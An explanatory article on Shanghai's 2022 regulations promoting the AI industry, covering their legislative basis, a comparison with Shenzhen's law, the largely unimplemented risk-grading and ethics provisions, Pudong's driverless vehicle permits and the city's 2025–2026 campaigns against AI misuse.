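# The Shanghai People's Congress and the 2022 Shanghai regulations on the AI industry

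## Who made the Shanghai AI Regulations, and what kind of law are they?

The *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022), or the Shanghai AI Regulations for short, are a Chinese local law of 72 articles. The Standing Committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress adopted them on 22 September 2022, and they took effect on 1 October. They were the first law on artificial intelligence passed by a provincial-level legislature in China. Most of the text sets out how the city government should help the industry grow through computing power, data, funding and government purchasing. Seven articles near the end deal with risk, ethics and security.

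### The legislature and its powers

Shanghai is one of four Chinese cities that answer directly to the central government and have the same rank as provinces. Its Municipal People's Congress meets in full session once a year, and between sessions a smaller permanent body, the Standing Committee, legislates for the city. The committee's rules of procedure require it to meet at least every two months, with more than half its members present (Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, 2024, English text). The city government, the Congress's specialised committees or any five members of the Standing Committee may submit a bill, and a steering group called the Chairperson's Meeting decides whether the Standing Committee will consider it. The rules also bind the committee to the leadership of the Communist Party. Lawmaking is routine in Shanghai, where legislators passed 27 legal documents in 2020 (Xing,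 2021).

The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on the Formulation of Local Rules and Regulations* (2023) reserves "especially important matters" for the full Congress, which can also amend or repeal what the Standing Committee has passed. The AI bill went through the Standing Committee, which is the ordinary route.

The Shanghai AI Regulations are a local regulation (地方性法规). They bind everyone in the city but rank fairly low in the national legal order. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the Constitution, national laws and the administrative regulations of the State Council (China's cabinet) all outrank them, while they outrank the rules that the city government issues on its own. If they conflict with a national ministry's rule, neither automatically prevails. The State Council considers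 the conflict first, and if it prefers the ministry's rule, the national legislature's standing committee decides. This has some practical importance for AI because much of China's national AI regulation takes the form of ministry-level rules.

A provincial-level legislature may fill in the details of national law for its own area and may regulate local affairs. It may also legislate on subjects that national law does not yet cover, except those reserved for national legislation, which include crimes, taxes and the basic institutions of civil law. If a national law follows, any local clause that contradicts it loses its force. Shanghai needed the power to legislate first because China had no national statute on AI in 2022, so Article 1 names no parent law and refers only to "the relevant laws and administrative rules" and the city's circumstances. Because Shanghai has no power to write tax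 law, Article 31 offers companies an extra tax deduction for AI research only as national provisions allow.

Since June 2021 Shanghai has been able to make a second kind of law, called Pudong regulations. The national legislature's standing committee authorised these regulations, which apply only in the Pudong New Area, a district on the east side of the city, and may depart from national rules. China Daily's *Pudong receives major legislation boost to reform and opening-up* (2021) reported the local decision that put this power into effect. According to the English version from the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress (2024), the decision requires the city to file each Pudong regulation with the national standing committee and the State Council and to explain where it has adapted national law. In *New laws promote business environment in Pudong* (Lin, 2023), Liu Yuqing, a deputy director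 of Pudong's own standing committee, said the power was mainly used to deal with "sticking points or bottlenecks" in existing law.

The Shanghai AI Regulations are ordinary citywide regulations, so they cannot waive a national rule for an AI company, even though Article 50 encourages Pudong to experiment. The legislature later used its separate power to legislate for Pudong to regulate driverless vehicles.

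### From industrial plan to law

The regulations grew out of industrial policy. On 27 December 2021 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, the city's economic department, issued its five-year plan for the AI industry, *上海市人工智能产业发展“十四五”规划* (2021). According to the plan, Shanghai had 1,149 key AI companies at the end of 2020. Its two goals were an AI "Shanghai highland" (上海高地) with international influence and a world-class industrial cluster. Both phrases reappear in the regulations, the cluster in Article 1 and the highland in Article 4. Article 6 puts the commission in charge of the sector.

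In mid-February 2022, seven weeks after the plan, the city's Justice Bureau announced the year's legislative programme. *上海发布2022年立法计划* (Shanghai Daily, 2022) lists a law on the AI industry among the new items, along with laws on preschool education and employment.

The draft became public at the start of September, during Shanghai's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The legislature took comments until 13 September, according to the regulatory news service MLex in *China's Shanghai issues draft measures for public consultation to boost AI industry* (2022). The draft already provided for an AI ethics committee and a regulatory sandbox, in which a new product may operate under limited, monitored conditions before ordinary rules apply to it. Both ideas therefore predate the public consultation.

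On 8 September, officials and company representatives held a consultation meeting at an AI and big-data park in Yangpu district, home to nearly 40 firms in the field. Xinmin Evening News (2022) reported the next day that the companies mostly wanted to know what the law would do for them. They wanted the clause supporting fast-track examination of AI patents to cover every patent useful to the AI industry, including patents on technologies that are not themselves AI. They also asked for a new clause to encourage private companies, so that industrial parks could more easily give their tenants subsidies and tax rebates.

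There is limited evidence that these requests changed the final text. The newspaper quoted the draft as supporting fast-track review for "AI patent applications" (人工智能专利申请). Article 35 of the Chinese text, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022), has "relevant patent applications in the AI field" (人工智能领域相关专利申请), which is slightly broader and closer to what the companies requested, though the change may only be a drafting edit. The second request seems to have failed. No article singles out private companies, although Article 13 promises small and medium-sized firms affordable public computing power and Article 18 promises them fair access to open data.

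The Standing Committee voted nine days after comments closed, which left little time for rewriting. Under the city's lawmaking rules, as worded in April 2023, the committee normally discusses a bill at two meetings and votes on it at a third, but it can vote at the second if members nearly agree. The pace in September 2022 looks more like the quicker route.

At the session that passed the AI law, the committee also passed a large revision of the rules on street cleaning and city appearance, and amended its own rules of procedure. In that afternoon's *Xinmin Evening News*, Yao (2022) gave most of a page to the street cleaning and appearance rules, which covered night markets and public toilets. The AI law got only a side column, which focused on the "behavioural bottom line" (行为底线), the list of things that AI developers must not do.

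At a press briefing on the day of adoption, Yan Rui, director of the Standing Committee's legislative affairs commission, said the law "places emphasis on industry innovation and guidance for future development" (Asia News Network, *Shanghai regulation to help boost AI*, 2022). *Shanghai heads for AI high ground* (Wang, 2022), a fuller account, reports that Yan also called it the city's second law on the digital economy. The first was presumably the data regulations of 2021.

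Wang's figures show that Shanghai's AI industry more than doubled between 2018 and 2021, before it had a law of its own. The city's larger AI companies, those with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan, had a combined output of 305.68 billion yuan in 2021, 2.28 times the 2018 figure, which works out to about 134 billion. The AI workforce grew from 100,000 to 230,000 over the same three years. Because the industry was already growing this fast, later growth is weak evidence that the law worked.

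A municipal website for businesses published the full text on 27 September, in a copy of the official announcement headed *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022). Companies that first saw the regulations there had four days before they came into force. The short notice probably troubled few people, since most of the articles give instructions to city departments.

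### Was it the first?

The state news agency Xinhua, in *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022), called the law "China's first provincial-level one in the AI sector". The qualifier "provincial-level" matters because Shenzhen, a technology centre next to Hong Kong that ranks below a province, had passed its own AI law 23 days earlier, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022). Shenzhen had also started much sooner, with a draft that the legal information service DataGuidance recorded as open for comment until 30 July 2021.

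| | Shenzhen | Shanghai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft open for comment | July 2021 | September 2022 |
| Adopted | 30 August 2022 | 22 September 2022 |
| In force | 1 November 2022 | 1 October 2022 |
| Kind of law | Special economic zone regulation | Local regulation |

Shenzhen belongs to Guangdong province and ranks below the provincial level, so Shanghai's law still counts as the first at that level. It also took effect a month before Shenzhen's. But it was not China's first law on the AI industry, and Shanghai's own evening paper credited Shenzhen with that two weeks before the Shanghai vote. Wang's wording, "provincial or municipality level", could mislead because Shenzhen is also a municipality in ordinary English.

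Shenzhen legislated as a special economic zone (last row of the table), a status that lets a city adapt national laws as long as it respects their basic principles. The opening article of Shenzhen's law cites "the basic principles of" (基本原则) laws and administrative regulations as its basis, while Shanghai's cites the "relevant laws and administrative regulations" themselves. Although Shenzhen ranks below Shanghai, it therefore had more freedom to adapt national law. Shanghai could have used a similar power within Pudong, but chose a law for the whole city.

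### What the 72 articles contain

| Chapter | Articles | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I. General provisions | 1–12 | 12 |
| II. Basic elements and scientific innovation | 13–26 | 14 |
| III. Development of the industry | 27–45 | 19 |
| IV. Applications | 46–63 | 18 |
| V. Governance and security | 64–70 | 7 |
| VI. Supplementary provisions | 71–72 | 2 |

Chapters II to IV, which are almost entirely promotional, make up 51 of the 72 articles, or about 70 percent. The governance chapter accounts for a tenth. A few governance measures appear in other chapters, and the governance chapter includes some promotion. Article 9, among the general provisions, has the economic department explore a negative list, which names restricted or forbidden activities and allows everything else. Article 16 encourages developers of algorithms that affect the public interest to submit evaluation reports and to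 explain in plain terms how the algorithms work. Within the governance chapter, Article 65 combines sorting AI products by risk with leniency for minor offences, and Article 70 begins by calling for more AI in schools, hospitals and care homes.

The promotional measures begin with computing power. Under Article 13, city departments plan public computing facilities, write procedures for allocating their use, and reward users with computing time. Article 18 calls for a regularly updated list of public datasets open to AI developers, with health and self-driving among the priority fields. It also encourages companies to trade data products on the Shanghai Data Exchange.

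The clauses on money are the most concrete. Article 31 directs special support to the first production run of a new AI chip and the first version of AI software, when a product has costs but no customers yet. Article 32 lets officials favour important AI projects in land use, permitted building height and energy quotas. Article 33 provides for a government AI investment fund and help with stock-market listings. Article 34 adds easier household registration, housing and school places for sought-after specialists. Easier registration can matter a good deal to newcomers because access to public services in China's big cities depends heavily on registration.

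Article 7 creates a committee of experts from universities, research institutes and companies to advise the city government on AI strategy. It deals with the development of the industry and is separate from the ethics committee in Article 66.

The usual verbs in the regulations are "encourage", "support", "promote" and "explore", and a duty to encourage is hard to breach. Under the city's lawmaking rules, again in the 2023 wording, provisions should be "clear, specific, targeted, and enforceable", and many of these articles would have difficulty meeting that standard. A few do give a named department a definite task. Article 46, for example, requires the economic department to draw up and update a list of demonstration applications, meaning uses of AI that the city wants others to copy. Government bodies and state-owned enterprises must then take the lead in adopting what is on the list and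 in buying "safe and reliable" AI products. Article 47 lets them buy innovative products without an open tender, given approval, even above the value at which a tender would normally be compulsory. These purchases may well help a young company more than a subsidy would.

Shanghai issued a list of demonstration applications in 2023, so this clause at least was carried out. It is less clear how much the law contributed, because the city was already doing similar things. In July 2022, two months before the law was adopted, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2022) asked organisations across the city to propose major uses for AI. It would publish these at the September conference and invite AI companies to offer solutions. Article 48 makes much the same exercise a standing duty. The July notice also cites a demand from the city's Party leadership for "ubiquitous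 super scenarios" (泛在的超级场景), and Article 4 of the law uses the same odd expression almost unchanged.

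## How do the regulations sort AI by risk, and has the scheme been put into practice?

The Shanghai AI Regulations deal with risk mainly in Article 65. Its opening paragraph requires the city government to update its rules as the technology changes and to "explore" sandbox supervision and graded governance, meaning stricter rules for riskier products. The article does not specify who may enter a sandbox, how long a trial may last or which ordinary rules would be relaxed.

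The next paragraph uses firmer language, saying that high-risk AI products and services "shall" come under list management. This means that the city puts them on an official list and reviews their compliance, testing for necessity, legitimacy and controllability. For low- and medium-risk products, the provider discloses first and the authorities intervene afterwards. The stated aim of this lighter treatment is to promote trial use. The three risk levels therefore fall under two sets of rules, divided between medium and high risk.

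The regulations don't define "high-risk", list examples or set criteria for it, and they leave the procedures to the city government. The article's last paragraph allows city departments to draw up a list of minor violations that carry no administrative penalty. Officials would instead criticise, advise or meet the offender.

The scheme also includes Articles 9 and 16. The negative list in Article 9 would restrict or forbid activities, whereas a product on the high-risk list could still be sold after review. Under Article 16, which also covers voluntary evaluation reports, the economic department is to explore a filing system for algorithm models that have passed testing, with a focus on their datasets, algorithm design and training. If the city built such a system, officials would have the record of what was in use that they would need for any serious grading by risk.

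### A diagnosis system and a shopping chatbot

Suppose one company sells hospitals a system that reads scans and suggests a diagnosis, and another sells online shops a chatbot that recommends products.

Most people would call the diagnosis system high-risk. Article 66 gives some support for this by naming life and health among the areas where the city's ethics committee should assess risks, but nothing connects the committee's assessments to the list in Article 65. If the system is high-risk, its provider has to pass the compliance review. The regulations don't explain the review's three tests, so any reading is a guess, but a natural one is that the hospital must need the system, its purpose and data must be lawful, and a doctor must be able to overrule it or switch it off. The regulations also don't specify which department does the review, whether it comes before the system is first used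 on a patient, whether a software update requires another review, or what happens to a product that fails.

Article 45 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress text promises companies help with the registration and approval of AI medical instruments, and refers to a special national approval procedure for innovative ones. A diagnosis system that counts as a medical instrument must therefore go through registration and approval whatever Shanghai does. It is unclear what a city review would add.

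The chatbot is presumably low- or medium-risk, so its provider should disclose something and then go ahead. The regulations don't specify what to disclose, or whether to disclose it to the public, the shop or a city department. They also don't indicate what would prompt the authorities to step in later. The risk grade could also change with use. A chatbot that recommends shoes is fairly harmless, but the same software might recommend medicines or consumer loans, and Article 65 doesn't specify whether the grade applies to the software or to its use.

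Under Article 16, the city would encourage the hospital supplier to submit an evaluation report and explain its algorithm in plain terms, because diagnosis plausibly involves the public interest. The chatbot company could probably ignore such a request, and the hospital supplier would probably also be legally free to decline.

### Did the city write the missing rules?

There is no sign that the scheme has been put into practice, though the evidence is indirect. The city government's general office set out its lawmaking for the year in *上海市人民政府2026年度立法工作计划* (2026). The plan lists 59 projects, from bills due to go to the legislature to topics for early research, but none concerns AI or the procedures that Article 65 calls for.

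In July 2026 the Shanghai news service Kankan News published *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善*, an approving account of the city's AI governance. It still described list management and prior disclosure as something the 2022 law "put forward" (提出). It named no list or procedures, though such an article would have had good reason to mention any that existed. It did mention a compliance guidance centre for large AI models, which an innovation hub called 模速空间 was trying out because companies had no reference point for compliance.

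Neither document mentions a negative list or an AI no-penalty list. Either list could still exist, because a city department could issue one as an ordinary notice, which a legislative plan would not include, and the plan covers only one year. But the risk scheme has most likely remained a framework. If so, the two companies in the example face the ordinary national rules on medical devices, data and consumer protection, and Article 65 changes little for them.

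### Should officials tolerate minor violations?

Weng Guanxing, a lawyer at the Shanghai firm Wintell & Co, defended the no-penalty clause when the law passed. Weng told Asia News Network that scientific research, including AI, is "a process of constantly making mistakes", and that allowing minor errors during research and development is an international convention. On this view, a young company that fears a fine for every mistake will avoid the experiments the city wants.

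The weak point in this argument is that legal violations differ from scientific mistakes. Unlike most failed experiments, collecting more personal data than a company should breaks the law and harms other people. The clause also applies outside the laboratory, since it covers violations in "AI development" generally and refers to keeping "production and business operations" within the law. With software, a breach that is trivial for one user may affect a million.

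The leniency has limits. Departments must draw up the list "in accordance with the law", and a local regulation can't cancel a penalty that national law makes compulsory. The clause concerns only administrative penalties, so it doesn't protect a company from an injured user's lawsuit. Officials already have some discretion over small cases, and a published list might make them more consistent. Much would depend on whether the list covered only first offences that the company corrected quickly and that harmed nobody, but Article 65 requires none of these conditions.

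### Shenzhen's version

Shenzhen's AI law, passed three weeks earlier, has nearly the same structure. The table compares Shanghai's clauses with those in the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022).

| | Shanghai | Shenzhen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk AI | List management and compliance review | Evaluation beforehand and risk warnings |
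| Low- and medium-risk AI | Prior disclosure and later control | Prior disclosure and later tracking |
| Basis for grading | None given | Risk, application scenario and scope of influence |
| Plain explanation of algorithms affecting the public interest | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Provider's assessment of possible harm | Voluntary evaluation reports | Compulsory ethics review and risk assessment |
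| Leniency for minor violations | No-penalty list | No equivalent |
| Detailed procedures | Left to the city government | Left to the city government |

Shenzhen's law requires more of providers than Shanghai's. Under Article 72, anyone who researches or applies AI must assess possible harm to national interests, public security, business order and people's rights, regardless of the grading scheme. A supplier of hospital AI in Shenzhen would therefore have had to make this assessment from the day the law took effect. The law sets no fines of its own for the acts it lists as forbidden, and refers instead to the Civil Code and to national laws on security, personal data and consumer protection.

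Shenzhen's version of the trial clause is more specific. Under Article 44, a company may pilot a low-risk product that no national or local standard covers, provided the product meets advanced international standards and does not affect national security, public interests or personal safety. But like Shanghai, Shenzhen left its risk levels undefined. Deng (2022), in *Shenzhen aims to be China's artificial intelligence hub with special guideline*, reported that the government planned to define low, medium and high risk later.

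### Driverless vehicles in Pudong

Shanghai's legislature did write a working system of graded permission for one kind of AI, driverless vehicles. On 23 November 2022, two months after the AI law, the Standing Committee adopted the *Provisions of Pudong New Area* on these vehicles (2022), which took effect on 1 February 2023. These are Pudong regulations, and their opening article uses the same "basic principles" formula as Shenzhen's AI law.

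The Pudong rules cover vehicles with neither a driver nor a safety officer. Shenzhen had connected-vehicle regulations in force from 1 August 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert, but those also cover cars in which a human must sometimes take over. Shanghai's municipal government had already used the same four stages that the Pudong rules apply to driverless vehicles in a citywide rule, the *上海市智能网联汽车测试与应用管理办法* (2021).

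| Stage | What the vehicle needs first | What the company may then do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Road testing | A clean record in tests with a driver | Drive on designated roads, without outside passengers or goods |
| Demonstration application | A clean record in driverless road tests | Carry passengers or goods on trial, after warning clients of the risks |
| Demonstration operation | A clean record in demonstration application | Charge fares, in relatively fixed areas and hours |
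| Commercial operation | Market access as a vehicle product, or equivalent recognition | Run a licensed transport business |

A clean record means the vehicle has driven a set distance or number of hours without committing a traffic violation or causing an accident. The rate at which a human had to intervene must also stay below a set value. Within the testing stage, a vehicle must complete low-risk tests before it attempts high-risk ones.

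For each of the first three stages, the company submits a safety self-declaration to Pudong's technology and economy department, or to the authority that runs the Lingang area in the district's southeast. Officials check the declaration with help from outside testing bodies and experts. Once they confirm it, the company can apply to the police for a temporary licence plate. It also needs an operating certificate from the transport authorities before it charges fares. The company must have remote monitoring, insurance and trained staff who can take control of the vehicle from a distance. Officials may accept test results from outside Pudong, and they can approve further vehicles of the same model as a batch after a spot check.

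The law leaves the distances and intervention rates to later rules, much as Article 65 does with its procedures, but here the rules followed quickly. On 3 February 2023 three city departments issued a technical test scheme for vehicles without a safety officer, and detailed implementing rules took effect on 22 March, according to the Pudong science and economy commission's *对浦东新区政协七届三次会议第130号提案的答复* (2024). The implementing rules fill twelve pages of the Pudong district government's gazette (2023). In June 2023 Pudong's legislature added rules for unmanned delivery and cleaning machines, which the driverless law had left to the district.

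Self-driving cars were probably much easier to regulate than AI in general. Officials can measure a car's risk in kilometres, accidents and interventions, and they can restrict the car to certain roads. No comparable measure works for both a diagnosis system and a chatbot. Companies also needed permission to put their cars on the road, so they had a strong interest in seeing the rules finished.

### Safety, data and who pays after an accident

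Vehicles in the first three stages must send data to a city platform in real time. Companies must report any software or hardware change that may affect performance, and make a new self-declaration for any major change to safety performance. These rules settle how updates to cars are handled, which Article 65 leaves open for the hospital system. Companies must also store important data in mainland China and undergo a security assessment before sending it abroad.

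After an accident, the company must stop the vehicle, raise the alarm and send staff if needed. It has two hours to upload video of at least the 90 seconds before the accident. It then analyses the causes, with officials taking part throughout, and keeps the report for at least a year.

The main penalty is losing permission. Three ordinary traffic violations, one serious violation such as running a red light, or an accident for which the vehicle bears at least equal responsibility will suspend that vehicle or all vehicles of its model. Three serious violations, or an accident for which the vehicle bears main or full responsibility, will end its permission. False data, or a program design that breaches ethical requirements and poses major security risks, can end the whole company's permission. The rule on program design is one of the few places where Shanghai attached a direct sanction to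 AI ethics.

After an accident, the police first decide responsibility under ordinary traffic law. If the vehicle's side is liable, the company to which the vehicle belongs pays the victim, subject to the usual insurance rules. It may then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the developer of the driving system, the carmaker or an equipment supplier. The victim therefore does not have to argue over whether a sensor or a line of code failed, and the companies, which have the records and lawyers to do so, settle that among themselves. Vehicle data can serve as evidence once the police have verified it.

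Companies seem to have welcomed the rules on responsibility. In Shine's *Pudong issues detailed rules for driverless vehicles on open roads*, an industry representative named Huang said having them "clears our worries" about commercial operation. But the rules leave the police to apply traffic law to a vehicle without a driver, which may be difficult in a close case.

### Permits and operations up to 2026

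By the end of 2025 the system had led to a sizeable trial. In *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告（2025年度）* (2026), the city's working group on connected vehicles published citywide figures that include vehicles with a safety officer on board.

| Citywide total, end of 2025 | |
| --- | --- |
| Companies with permits of any kind | 41 |
| Vehicles with permits of any kind | 932 |
| Distance driven in tests | Over 34.55 million km |
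| Consortia in demonstration operation | 13 |
| Vehicles in demonstration operation | 192 |
| Orders completed | About 556,000 |
| Open test roads | About 5,239 km |

By then, Pudong had opened nearly all its roads to testing. According to the Pudong New Area government's *Shanghai to expand autonomous driving areas in Pudong New Area* (2025), a city official had announced this aim in July 2025, just after the city issued a new batch of demonstration operation licences. The aim excluded key areas such as the Lujiazui financial district.

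Much less of this activity was fully driverless. The working group distinguishes between vehicles with an empty driver's seat, which may still carry a safety officer, and vehicles with nobody on board. According to its figures, the self-driving trucks at Yangshan port had driven more than 800,000 km in total, including about 40,000 km with an empty driver's seat and a little over 5,200 km, less than one percent of the total, with nobody on board. In August 2026 IT Times reported that residents of Jinqiao, in Pudong, could hail a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, while driverless trucks were still being tested in Lingang.

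The working group reports no permits for commercial operation, the final stage. One obstacle is that even under the faster process Shanghai's legislature created for Pudong, a vehicle needs market access as a product, which is largely a national matter and outside the city's control. A draft revision of the citywide testing measures explicitly requires the vehicle to appear in the catalogue of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology or to have equivalent recognition.

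The same draft would limit the savings from removing the driver by requiring, in principle, one remote safety operator per vehicle, though with approval one operator could watch up to three. It would also make companies assess the AI safety risks of highly automated vehicles before using them in trials to carry passengers or goods. This is the kind of compulsory AI risk assessment that Article 65 might have produced, but it comes from vehicle regulators and applies only to vehicles.

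Companies and officials expect self-driving services to grow. A January 2026 city action plan aims for more than six million passenger trips in self-driving vehicles by 2027 and over 5,000 km of open roads, though the city had already reached the road target. In August the ride-hailing company CaoCao and the Shanghai taxi operator Dazhong agreed to explore a robotaxi service. They planned to start with limited demonstrations and gave no launch date or fleet size, according to Monika (2026), in *CaoCao Inc., Dazhong Transportation plan Shanghai Robotaxi partnership*. Some businesses still found the approvals cumbersome. Lu (2026), in *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats*, quotes Sun Yin, chairman of the Eastern Hongqiao Group, asking for detailed rules for commercial self-driving vehicles and a single approvals service, so that companies "don't have to jump through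 multiple hoops".

### Newer rules on maps and taxis

A self-driving car records its surroundings, and in China this can count as surveying, which the state controls for security reasons. The Pudong rules allowed trials of high-precision maps only with national authorisation. Shanghai's planning bureau ran such trials from 2022 and issued trial guidelines on mapping security in August 2025.

On 29 July 2026 the Standing Committee passed a new surveying and mapping regulation, in force since 1 October. According to TMTPost, its main clause on vehicles covers coordinates and street images of the vehicle and nearby road facilities. Anyone who collects, stores, transmits or processes such data must follow surveying law and national rules, whether the car is in testing or in regular service. The clause seems to add few new duties, since it refers back to existing law, but it makes clear that mapping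 controls also apply to robotaxis carrying paying passengers. Yicai noted that the regulation also covers surveying by drones.

In October 2026 a draft taxi regulation went out for public comment. According to the text on China National Radio's website, it would have the city promote the safe use of autonomous driving in taxis in a lawful and orderly way, with guidance from the transport and police departments. The draft's general licensing rules are still written for human drivers, who must have three years' driving experience and be no older than 63.

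## What do the regulations forbid, and how do they protect people and their data?

Apart from the risk scheme in Article 65, the governance chapter forbids certain uses of AI, protects some groups of people and requires the city to set up an expert committee on AI ethics. These other provisions don't depend on the unfinished risk scheme, so they have applied since October 2022. Most local protection for personal data comes from the data regulations that the same legislature passed in November 2021.

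### The ethics committee

Article 66 gives the committee six duties:

- take the lead in writing ethical guidelines for AI
- guide universities, research institutes and companies in studying AI ethics, and promote participation in debates and rule-writing in China and abroad
- encourage AI companies to explore their own systems for ethical safety
- assess the potential risks of AI in key areas such as health and public security
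- give advice on AI ethics, including to government departments that are making decisions
- educate the public

All of these are advisory. The article gives the committee no power to approve or stop a product, demand a company's records or penalise anyone. China Justice Observer's *Shanghai Promulgates China’s First Local Regulations on AI Industry* (2022) says the committee is to "demarcate the boundary of AI applications", which seems too strong, because the committee can describe a boundary in its guidelines but no article obliges companies to follow them. The guidelines might still gain some force through Article 67, which requires anyone who develops or uses AI to observe "ethical standards". A city department could treat the guidelines as those standards, though the regulations don't link the two.

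It is unclear whether the city ever set up the ethics committee. A founding notice, member list or guidelines would normally be public, but none is easy to find. The drafting may be part of the reason. In the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress text, Article 66 requires "this Municipality" to set up the committee but gives no responsible department, deadline or membership rules. Article 7, by contrast, makes the city government responsible for creating the AI strategy committee and specifies where its experts should come from.

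Shanghai has publicised similar bodies before. In July 2019 the city's economic department announced an expert committee on the security of the AI industry (*Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established*, 2019). He Jifeng, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directed the committee, which issued an initiative on safe AI development. In November 2021 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization named all 31 members of an expert committee on data trading. The lack of any such announcement for the ethics committee is therefore some evidence that it doesn't exist, although it may work without publicity or under another name.

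City departments have done some ethics work without an ethics committee. In 2023 Zhou Liyun, a member of the city's political advisory body, complained that coordination of research ethics lagged and that ethics education was inadequate. In its reply, *对市政协十四届一次会议第0155号提案的答复* (2023), the city's science and technology commission cited the Shanghai AI Regulations as one of several local laws that cover ethics. It also cited a platform that builds ethics review into the management of publicly backed research projects, and credited the economic department with making companies more aware of ethics. The July 2026 article by 看看新闻Knews praised Shanghai for a governance system that combines policy, technology and ethics, but didn't mention an ethics committee. The national ethics review measures of 2026 may leave a city committee with less to do.

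### What Article 67 forbids

Article 67 applies to anyone who researches, develops or uses AI in Shanghai. Most of what it forbids was already illegal under national law. The table splits two of the article's six items to match them with the main national laws.

| Forbidden under Article 67 | Main national laws |
| --- | --- |
| Products or services that endanger state or public security | Data Security Law, Cybersecurity Law, Criminal Law |
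| Products or services that endanger a user's safety or property | Product quality and consumer protection laws |
| Products or services that infringe privacy or personal information rights | Personal Information Protection Law, Civil Code |
| Products or services that discriminate against a user by ethnicity, race, sex, age, occupation or religion | No single law |
| Price discrimination or consumer fraud by algorithm | Consumer protection and personal information laws |
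| Monopoly or unfair competition by algorithm | Anti-Monopoly Law, Anti-Unfair Competition Law |
| Uses of deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media) that the state prohibits | National internet rules |
| Other breaches of law, public order or good customs | Whichever law applies |

The clause on deep synthesis prohibits only what national rules prohibit. A face-swapped video, for example, is illegal under the clause only if a national rule prohibits that use. The city therefore doesn't have to amend its regulations when national rules change, but a company can't learn from the clause alone what it may do.

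The ban on price discrimination is more specific. Article 67 forbids the shopping chatbot from the earlier example from quoting higher prices to customers who seem likely to pay them, but it doesn't explain how to tell this from an ordinary discount for students or new customers. The 2021 data regulations are slightly more helpful because they forbid only "unreasonable" (不合理) differences in price and other terms when a company uses personal information to make automated decisions.

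The ban on discrimination may be the most useful item, because the main Chinese rules against discrimination concern employment, while this one covers products and services. Read literally, though, it protects only users. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software isn't a user and has to rely on Article 69.

Article 64, which opens the chapter, puts AI under China's "overarching vision on national security", a broad official doctrine, and calls for the city to protect the industry's supply chains. City departments must also inspect and supervise the security of AI applications "in accordance with the law". That phrase suggests the inspectors use powers they already have.

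### Biometrics, employees and people who need alternatives

Article 68 covers companies that provide biometric identification, such as face recognition, and those that give them technical support. They must adopt secure and controllable safeguards and set up systems to manage their algorithms. The city's cyberspace office, which regulates the internet, supervises them along with other departments. The article doesn't ban any use of face recognition or mention consent, but the data regulations deal with both.

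Under Article 69, an employer that uses AI to help with recruitment, promotion, job assignment or discipline must follow the law and ethical norms, set no discriminatory conditions and protect employees' rights. The article doesn't give an employee who suspects the software is unfair a right to see how it works or to have a person reconsider the decision. The data regulations do give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them, and a right to refuse decisions made only by automated means. An employer may easily get around the second right by having a manager approve whatever the software recommends.

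Under Article 70, public services that use AI must take full account of the needs of elderly people, disabled people, women and minors, and offer alternatives "as called for". For example, a hospital that moves its appointment booking to an app would presumably have to keep a counter or a telephone line for patients who can't use it. The duty covers public services, so a private shop or bank may fall outside it. The words "as called for" leave the provider some room to decide when an alternative is necessary.

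### A law without a liability chapter

Chinese regulations often end with a chapter on legal liability, which specifies who may punish a violation and how. The Shanghai AI Regulations have no such chapter and go straight from governance to two supplementary articles. Local regulations can set fines, so the omission was a choice, and it fits a law whose main purpose is to promote the AI industry. It also makes the no-penalty list in Article 65 slightly odd, since the regulations set no penalties for officials to waive.

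To punish a breach of Article 67, an official has to find a national law that the same conduct violates. For the chatbot's prices, that could be the consumer protection law or the Personal Information Protection Law. An injured customer could also sue for compensation under national civil law. If no national law covers the conduct, the company probably faces no penalty for breaking the Shanghai regulation. Shenzhen's AI law also relies on national penalties, but it names the relevant laws.

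The practical loss may be small for most of the list, because national law covers so much of it. It matters more for duties found only in Shanghai's regulations, such as the biometric companies' algorithm management systems and the alternatives in public services. If a service provider ignores these duties, an official could probably do little more than order or persuade it to comply.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

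Shanghai's cyberspace office ran large-scale campaigns against AI misuse in 2025 and 2026 as part of nationwide drives directed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the central internet regulator.

The 2025 campaign began in late April and covered six types of violation. According to TechNode, these included apps that undress people in photographs, cloning faces or voices without permission, and AI services that had not registered. The office directed platforms including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD, the owner of the shopping site Pinduoduo, to clean up their services. The platforms removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents, and penalised over 1,400 accounts. Three AI services faced penalties for failing to meet registration requirements. By then Shanghai had registered 82 large models and 87 applications. A later report by the 上海市科学技术委员会, the city's science and technology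 commission, put the number of large models at 137.

MLex's *Shanghai tightens oversight of AI platforms in national crackdown* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the office summoned 17 platforms to a special enforcement meeting, including app stores, open-source communities, social media and shopping sites. An announcement that Sina Finance carried on 5 June described a four-month campaign in two phases. The first phase covered problems with AI services, including unregistered models, weak safety review, unsafe training data, data poisoning (planting bad data to corrupt a model's answers) and missing labels on AI-generated content. The second covered what people publish with AI, such as false information, impersonation, content that harms minors and mass-produced junk, which the announcement calls "digital swill" (数字泔水).

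| | Shanghai, 2025 | Shanghai, phase one, 13 May–26 June 2026 | Shanghai, phase two, late June–28 July 2026 | All China, phase one, April–early July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts or items removed or blocked | Over 820,000 | Over 4.87 million | Over 1.74 million | Over 6 million |
| Accounts penalised or closed | Over 1,400 | Over 18,000 | Over 4,200 | Over 26,000 |
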